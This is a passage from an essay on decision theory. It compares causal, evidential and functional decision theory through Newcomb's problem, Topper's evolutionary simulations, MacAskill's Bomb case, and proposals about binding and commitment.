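None of the candidates he examines fully satisfies him. Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", you follow the strategy you would have chosen by your initial credences, before you had any evidence. On a causal reading, you must therefore estimate, without evidence, the probability that the prediction has not yet been made. If that probability is below about 0.001, the theory recommends two-boxing, because a smaller chance of influencing $1 million is worth less than a sure $1,000. Yet people whose theory recommends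 one-boxing would still end up richer.

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every proper trial. On his view, the rational act is the one recommended by whichever theory does best under the conditions we are studying. His requirements for a proper trial don't exclude Newcomb's Revenge, since its demon responds to what people would do and not to their theory. If the Revenge were common enough, his standard would seem to favour people who two-box in Newcomb's problem. Whether you should leave the $1,000 would then depend partly on how many such demons there are, which is a lot to accept in order to tie rationality to success.

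### Evolution in a computer

Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tries to settle the matter by simulation. Agents of several types play a game for 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, favouring low earners. It also reassigns 0.1% to a random type. This process repeats for many generations. Topper leaves out EDT, citing its problems and its unpopularity.

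His first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 7 each, and if both defect, they get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of agents who always defect (as followers of CDT would), agents who always cooperate, and followers of FDT. Each player receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. Followers of FDT work out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicates another follower of FDT. In the first generation, their expected payoff is 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

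FDT came to dominate, and usually still did when Topper changed the settings. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, followers of FDT always defected and spread no faster than followers of CDT. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for FDT's followers to take over eventually. They also took over when they started as a small minority, but only with mutation switched on. Without mutation, followers of CDT kept their majority of about nine to one.

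This game fails the same-policy test because followers of FDT are, in effect, rewarding each other for following FDT. The signal reveals which theory a player follows, so other players would treat a follower of CDT as a defector even if that player cooperated in exactly the same circumstances as a follower of FDT.

The transparent Newcomb's problem avoids this, because the predictor there forecasts what the agent will do. Topper started with 3,000 agents, half following each theory, and set the prizes at 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The expected earnings per round are:

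- One-box on seeing a full box: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910
- Two-box: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT had a ninefold advantage and spread so quickly that even a population that began with only CDT followers reached the same state within 200 generations.

Topper then drew the prizes, up to 1,000,000, and the accuracy, between 50% and 100%, at random. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. If *p* is the accuracy, one-boxing pays better when the large prize is more than *p*/(2*p* − 1) times the small one. At 68.9% accuracy, the large prize must be more than about 1.8 times the small one. If we draw two prizes independently and call the larger one the large prize, roughly 61% of games should meet the condition, so three runs out of six is about what we would expect.

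In the remaining games, followers of FDT also take both boxes and earn the same as everyone else. They can't lose in this environment because Topper programmed them to choose whichever policy earns more against the predictor, and programmed followers of CDT to always two-box. The simulation shows how fast a ninefold advantage spreads, but the advantage comes from arithmetic that two-boxers never disputed. If the program used Newcomb's Revenge and its agents kept their dispositions for Newcomb's problem, CDT would spread instead.

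Topper's last game shows how much can depend on the programming. Players guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they come to two thirds of the average guess. A third of them guess at random. In the first round, followers of CDT guess 23.68 and followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. But Topper programmed CDT's followers to ignore one another when estimating the average, which he admits makes their behaviour "perhaps rather shallow". CDT allows its followers to predict one another's guesses. If both groups predicted everybody correctly, they would all guess 20, and FDT would have no advantage.

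### How often people meet such problems

We can't learn from simulations how much weight Newcomb's problem deserves in real life. Nate Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) that it deserves a great deal. He calls a situation Newcomblike whenever information about what you will decide leaks through channels you don't control, and other people act on it. The information only has to correlate with what you will do. For example, we form impressions of strangers almost instantly, read expressions they can't suppress, and get to know people before we hire them or share a home with them.

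His example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. If she comes across as shy, acting timidly gets her nothing, and acting boldly gets her laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates come across as confident if they are going to act boldly and as shy if they are going to act timidly. Once the interview has begun, a follower of CDT reasons that timidity can't hurt her and might spare her the laughter, so she acts timidly, comes across as shy, and doesn't get the job. Bold candidates would do better on average even if the connection were very weak, as long as a candidate's manner matched her later behaviour more than about 50.0025% of the time.

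But the claim that most human decisions are Newcomblike is weaker than it sounds. Soares grants that in many such situations, what others know about you doesn't affect your payoffs enough to matter. He also grants that people usually do well in the rest, because they care about their reputations and have a sense of honour and fairness that changes what they stand to gain. These situations therefore don't increase the weight of the problems in which the theories earn different amounts.

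It is also unclear how many of them support FDT in particular. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that a follower of FDT wouldn't pay a human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver reads faces and doesn't run the hitchhiker's decision procedure. Another suggests that a human driver may still be a good predictor of a human who follows FDT as well as she can. It is hard to say who is right without an account of when a forecast depends on a procedure's output.

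Schwarz accepts that cases resembling blackmail or a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's twin "arguably come up a lot", and even that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But to build a successful agent, he would have it follow CDT and care what happens to others. In his version of the dilemma, two prisoners who confess get five years each and two who stay silent get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own should stay silent if the twin does, since that means two years in total instead of ten. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way, so CDT never gives her a reason to confess. The agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz says this kind of situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours".

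In 2023 a reader objected that people assess one another's trustworthiness all the time, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that this might make Newcomb-like problems common for people who want only money or pleasure. Real people also care about integrity, doing the right thing and punishing unfair offers.

The last item on that list matters because simple kindness does badly among people who exploit it. A follower of CDT who valued her opponent's payoff as much as her own would cooperate with everybody in Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, and unconditional cooperators earned the least there. She would need to care about others more selectively, as most people do. With that amendment, Schwarz's explanation of why decent people prosper is close to Soares's, and how often such situations arise does little to decide between their theories.

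Another reader told Schwarz in 2022 that how often a problem occurs is irrelevant. The reader compared thought experiments to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of code, and argued that a theory that passes all of them should also do well in ordinary life, even if the tests are contrived. On this view, giving the agent kinder goals only hides the faults in her theory. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails every test he had described.

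## Whether a decision theory ranks acts, dispositions or procedures

Schwarz and his reader disagree about what counts as passing a test partly because they are testing different things. Schwarz asks whether someone standing in front of the boxes makes the best choice open to her. The reader treats a decision theory as a program and asks how well it does whenever somebody runs it, so a theory can do well on one test and badly on the other.

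### A standard and a method

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy. One is between a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging something, and a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent's king, but a player who thought about nothing else would usually lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian believes the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more of it by almost never lying than by calculating each time whether to lie.

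The other distinction concerns what a theory evaluates, which may be acts, characters, motives or sets of rules. A theory may also evaluate one of these in terms of another. In Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, the best rules are those with the best consequences, and an act is right if it conforms to them. An act can therefore be right even if a different act would have had better consequences.

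CDT and EDT assess acts. MacAskill couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to assess acts, agents, characters, procedures or the outputs of procedures. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility, and whether they do depends on what we compare.

### What "more utility" compares

In the transparent problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the comparisons come out like this:

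| What we compare | What earns more |
|---|---|
| Two acts, once you have seen a full box | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| Two policies for a full box, before the forecast | One-boxing, by about $979,000 |
| The same policies over many rounds, with a new forecast each time | One-boxing, by about $979,000 a round |
| The same policies over many rounds that all begin with a full box | Two-boxing, by $1,000 a round |
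| Two theories over a whole life | It depends which problems the person meets |

MacAskill quotes passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to make different comparisons. In some, followers of FDT get more of what they want out of life. In others, an agent does better on average if she faces a dilemma repeatedly, which could mean either of the two rows about repeated rounds. Elsewhere, followers of FDT achieve more utility "in expectation", but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when to calculate the expectation.

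He thinks they most often mean the comparison over a whole life. If so, they are looking for the best procedure to run, and FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT. He adds that none of the three would be the best procedure. Considering every possible act and state of the world would take years, so people rely on rough rules they can apply in time.

This is a good objection to the argument about a whole life, but it doesn't refute FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe its follower as having "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters", and they tell her to act on it even if she does badly given what she has actually observed. They therefore have a view about what to do in front of a full box, and it contradicts CDT. Schwarz takes them to propose measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent. On that reading, FDT resembles Hooker's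 theory, since it judges policies by their results and acts by whether they fit the best policy.

### The right person and the right act

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT without giving up CDT. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right *x* is the one that maximises expected utility, whatever kind of thing *x* is. If we measure expected utility causally, the result is global CDT. Applied to the transparent problem, it gives two verdicts:

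- Before the predictor studies you, the right sort of person to be is one who would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box.
- Once you see the million, the right act is to take both boxes.

MacAskill treats the Prisoner's Dilemma, blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker the same way. He thinks it is inaccurate to call such behaviour "rational irrationality", as some people do, because the disposition is rational but the act it leads to is irrational, so no single thing is both.

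The problem with this view is that nobody can reliably satisfy both verdicts. If you leave the $1,000, you act wrongly, but if you take it, you were probably the wrong sort of person. A utilitarian who never breaks promises has a similar problem, since she will sometimes keep one she should have broken. But she can say she needs the habit because she is bad at spotting the exceptions. You can't say that in front of a full box, because you know you are looking at an exception, and the right sort of person would still act wrongly by leaving the $1,000.

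Global CDT's verdict on the disposition also depends on when you evaluate it. The disposition to leave the $1,000 is worth acquiring before the forecast. Afterward it is worth losing, because it can no longer put money in the box and will cost you $1,000 if the box is full. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, you never had a chance to acquire the disposition in time. Someone who follows FDT would still leave the $1,000 in that case, provided the forecast came from an accurate model of their reasoning, so global CDT doesn't recover all of FDT's advice.

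The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a similar division in a comment on a July 2026 post by the blogger Elias Schmied. He thinks CDT and FDT are both correct, CDT about the rational act and FDT about the rational decision algorithm. He says Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't output the rational act, though we naively expect it to. Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes FDT, because its follower is settling what her fixed algorithm outputs, not comparing algorithms as if she could swap hers for another. If he is right, FDT competes with CDT, since settling the output is how she decides what to do.

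### A bomb in the box

MacAskill rejects FDT mainly because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that if you know what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. You don't need a theory of expected utility for this, because nothing is uncertain. If someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain about the world, he says a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

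Leaving $1,000 beside a visible million already violates the principle, but this doesn't bother one-boxers, who walk away with a million dollars. MacAskill therefore describes a case with a much worse outcome:

1. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs you $100.
2. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left.
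3. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases.
4. You see a bomb in Left. She has also left you a note, which explains that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb there.
5. If you take Left, you will burn slowly to death.
6. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

CDT and EDT tell you to pay the $100, while FDT tells you to take Left. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. If your policy is to take Left on seeing the bomb, the predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves no bomb, so you pay nothing. You burn once in a trillion trillion cases, so the average cost is *D* divided by a trillion trillion. If your policy is to take Right, she nearly always foresees this and leaves a bomb, so you pay $100. Taking Left therefore costs less on average unless *D* is more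 than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

The calculation assumes that the simulated person also saw a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter on his essay points out that if the simulated person saw an empty Left box, she would take it, as anyone would. A visible bomb would then mean that the predictor had made a mistake, and your response to it would have had no influence on the prediction. Even UDT would then recommend paying the $100. Schmied's post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, avoids the ambiguity with a variant in which the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. The discussion below assumes this variant.

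The case then has much in common with one-boxing before a full box:

| | Transparent problem | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What you see | $1,000,000 in box B | A bomb in Left |
| What a follower of FDT does | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes Left |
| What this costs her now | $1,000 | Her life |
| What her policy saves or earns on average | About $979,000 | Almost $100 |
| How often people with her policy see this | 99 times in 100 | Once in a trillion trillion |

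One-boxing with the million in view and taking Left with the bomb in view both violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent knows exactly what each act will get her. But the one-boxer sees what her policy usually gets her, whereas the agent who takes Left is proving the predictor wrong, and her policy has brought her only the bomb. Someone could therefore think it sensible to leave the $1,000 but not to take Left. A follower of FDT can't use this difference to accept one choice and reject the other, because she makes both by the same calculation.

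The online post *coherent care* presents a less gruesome case that matches Bomb more closely, a version of the transparent problem in which UDT tells you to leave the $1,000 even when box B is empty. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 on seeing the box *empty*, and is right 99% of the time. You can safely take both boxes whenever box B is full. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when box B is empty averages $990,990, and a policy of taking it averages $11,000. But if you have the better policy and find box B empty, you get nothing. Anyone who would accept that loss but would not take Left in Bomb is probably reacting to the stakes rather than the reasoning.

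### How you came to be there

Demski accepts that UDT takes Left and denies that this is bizarre. He argues from his principle that a decision problem must come with some predictable way for agents to end up in it. In his reply to MacAskill, he calls this the problem's "construction" and judges agents by how well they handle all of it. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's examination of you and her tiny error rate. A policy of taking Left does best under the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill describes the situation after the bomb has appeared, but his story includes other ways things could have gone, and Demski insists on counting them.

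The construction would fail if the predictor never made mistakes, because nobody who would take Left could then find a bomb there. Demski thinks this can count in a theory's favour, since its followers make certain bad situations impossible. He refers to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) for this idea.

A policy judged by your original probabilities can still use what you learn later, as Demski's answer to MacAskill about the two sandwiches showed. Suppose you began 70% confident that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and that eating the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. By those probabilities, always choosing avocado scores 0.7, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer scores 1.

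But your policy has no effect on which sandwich you turn out to like. In Bomb, your policy affects whether you see a bomb, so the best policy can require an act that is terrible once you have seen the bomb. MacAskill's remaining objection is that he doesn't see why we should judge your choice by how well you would do in possible worlds you aren't in.

Demski's principle doesn't answer this, because a follower of CDT has no reason to accept it. It also has an uncomfortable consequence when two people each face a bomb and the same note, but the predictor simulated one of them looking at a bomb and the other looking at an empty box. By Demski's standard, the first should burn to death and the second should pay $100, although each act would have the same result for both of them. He would say their problems are different. MacAskill would say the difference lies entirely in the past and can't be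 worth dying for.

### Binding yourself before the forecast

Both sides agree that someone who can commit before the forecast should commit to leaving the $1,000, as the follower of CDT who bought a lock for box A did. Schwarz found that many of his undergraduates argued for one-boxing in this way. Few of them followed EDT, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent.

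Schwarz borrows the term "binding" for such a commitment from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. He is willing to suppose that ideally rational agents can bind themselves and would do so here. Such an agent will take one box when the time comes, but he thinks she won't *decide* to, because binding has turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without consulting its information and goals. So on his view nobody can rationally choose to one-box, even though a rational agent might end up doing it.

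Whether this is convincing depends on how the binding works. Meacham (2010) distinguishes two conceptions of binding in *Binding and Its Consequences*. On the first, an agent has an extra option that takes her straight to the outcome of a plan, much as a lock on box A does. On the second, she has the willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. Schwarz is clearly right about the lock, which leaves her nothing to decide. But someone with willpower sees the $1,000, knows she could pick it up, remembers her plan and walks away. We would normally call that a choice, as we do when someone keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

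Meacham points out that a follower of standard decision theory can't use willpower to carry out a plan the theory forbids, because she would then no longer be following it. Schwarz's automaton avoids this contradiction only because it makes no decision that the theory could forbid.

The theories also disagree about when binding is worthwhile. If the predictor takes any binding into account, their followers behave as follows:

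| When she can bind herself to leave the $1,000 | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Binds | Binds |
| After the forecast, before she sees the boxes | Doesn't bind | Binds |
| After she sees a full box | Doesn't bind | Doesn't bind |

After the forecast, an agent can't cause the box to be full by binding herself to take one box, but until she looks, binding herself is still excellent evidence that the box is full. This matters for the argument from riches if we accept what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which he draws from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Followers of EDT end up poor in the transparent problem only if they can't bind themselves before looking, so their poverty doesn't count against EDT. The poverty of CDT's followers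 still counts against CDT when the forecast came before the agent's birth, because a follower of CDT then sees no point in binding herself. If the principle is right, two-boxers can't answer a follower of EDT by pointing to the transparent problem.

Meacham rejects the principle. A footnote, which credits the point to Elga, describes a rule that the principle would excuse if we applied it without restriction. The rule tells you to maximise expected utility if you can bind yourself and to *minimise* it if you can't. It gives bad advice only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason.

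Some of these cases involve no predictor. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting any single piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many others, so she does better to accept each offer. She eats the whole apple and ends up at −9, when she could have stopped after 100 pieces and had almost 1. Nobody rewards irrationality here, so two-boxers can't attribute every conflict between good acts and good policies to a predictor.

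### Making the disposition itself rational

Schwarz accepts that a rational agent may blindly carry out an irrational act, but several philosophers do not. David Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too. On his view, a person with the right disposition acts rationally when she leaves the $1,000.

Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory includes "critical points", the moments when a person's dispositions form. A reader explained to Schmied how this might handle counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you for $100 because a coin landed tails. You ask which disposition an idealised agent would have adopted with only the information you had at the critical point. She wouldn't have known how the coin would land, so she would have adopted the disposition to pay. You don't need to have thought about the problem beforehand.

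Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham considers in the same 2010 paper, tells you to act as you would have bound yourself to act given your initial credences. Schmied calls it the closest academic relative of FDT and notes that it shares FDT's drawback of making burning to death the rational act in his version of Bomb.

Spohn (2011), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. An ordinary causal model of a decision includes the acts and their effects. Spohn's "reflexive" model also includes the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of what she does. A follower of CDT can then take into account the other effects of her state of mind, such as the predictor's forecast.

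Spohn applies the same method to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before you would drink, and you keep it even if you change your mind. This is very close to the transparent problem, with a day's illness in place of the forgone $1,000. He argues that drinking can be rational.

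Defenders of these theories agree with Schwarz about how a well-prepared agent will behave, but disagree with him about whether her act is itself rational or only a bad consequence of something else that was rational. The argument for calling the act rational is that it would be strange to advise someone to become a certain sort of person and then criticise her for acting like one. The argument against is that we often accept a drawback for the sake of a benefit, and the drawback doesn't become good in itself because the benefit was worth having.

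### Two attempts at a settlement

Two proposals from July 2026 try to get past this disagreement. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied suggests that you make a "great commitment" now, before you meet any predictors, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You don't need to know yet what this covers, since working that out is the task of commitment theory. Schmied claims that the commitment leads to the same choices as FDT, though a two-boxer can make it and still call leaving the $1,000 irrational.

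When Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational", Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one concerning decisions and the other commitments. Dai asked whether this made the concept any clearer or was only meant to make the advice easier to accept.

Other readers of Schmied doubted that they could or should make the commitment. One would pay a few hundred dollars to honour it but wouldn't burn to death for it, and accepted that this policy would do slightly worse on average. Another made the familiar objection that someone might punish you for having made the commitment.

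Yudkowsky objected that a follower of CDT who makes a grand commitment becomes what he calls "Son-of-CDT", not a follower of FDT. When she decides what to commit to, she counts only what her commitment will cause. It can influence forecasts made later but not those already made, so she has no reason to let it cover the earlier ones. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. That may be true of real life, but in the transparent problem the predictor makes her prediction before you choose, and possibly before you have heard of the grand commitment.

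Pragmatic FDT, a proposal that appeared a few days earlier, tries to repair the theory without redefining "rational". It responds to two of MacAskill's objections. The first is that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. If the sign means what it means to us, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same thing. The second is that FDT must switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing as we gradually turn a mere statistical indicator, such as a gene, into a proper predictor.

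A follower of pragmatic FDT starts with whatever CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making and estimates how likely each match is to be real. A match counts if she can translate the inputs and outputs of one process into those of the other, so the foreign calculator qualifies. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by relying on a match. In Newcomb's problem, a probability of about one in a thousand that the forecast is such a match is enough, because she is risking $1,000 to gain about $1,000,000.

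An agent who follows FDT one-boxes if the predictor simulates her and two-boxes if it bases its prediction on her nationality. This concedes MacAskill's point that FDT often recommends two-boxing, but it makes the abrupt switch between the two recommendations look harmless. Any theory that compares expected payoffs has to switch somewhere, as EDT does when it moves from two-boxing to one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005.

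The same proposal treats predictors who respond to what you *would* do as players in a game. Bomb becomes a ransom demand, like the blackmail case in which a criminal locks a company's data and asks for $100. If refusals cost the criminal money, she will hardly ever target a company known for refusing, but the company suffers badly if she misjudges it. Game theorists are used to strategies that do well overall but badly in an unlikely case. In 2017, a correspondent of MIRI had similarly suggested that FDT might turn unclear problems about predictors into games that standard methods can solve.

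The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, but the criminal has a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks, and the company will usually have other criminals to deter. MacAskill made you the last person in the universe to rule out reasons like deterrence. The proposal leaves open the old question in game theory of whether to carry out a threat or promise once doing so no longer helps you. According to the proposal, critics are judging the unlucky case while defenders are judging the policy, and the word "rational" probably can't settle which of them is right.

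Schmied doesn't think the new framing settles the matter either. It is part of a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which holds that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments. When discussing Bomb, Schmied describes one of these commitments as the claim that what you see in front of you is, in some sense, almost certainly not real.

The proposals narrow the dispute. If someone has already committed herself, both sides can predict what she will do, agree that the commitment was worth making, and disagree only about what to call her act. But suppose a woman who has never thought about predictors or committed herself to anything finds a full box in front of her. She should take the $1,000 according to CDT and leave it according to FDT. She has no causal reason to make the great commitment now instead of after taking the $1,000. Schmied can say that she should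 leave the money anyway, because it would have been good to have committed herself to leaving it. But since she never did, her reason can't be that she is keeping a commitment, and the advice amounts to FDT.
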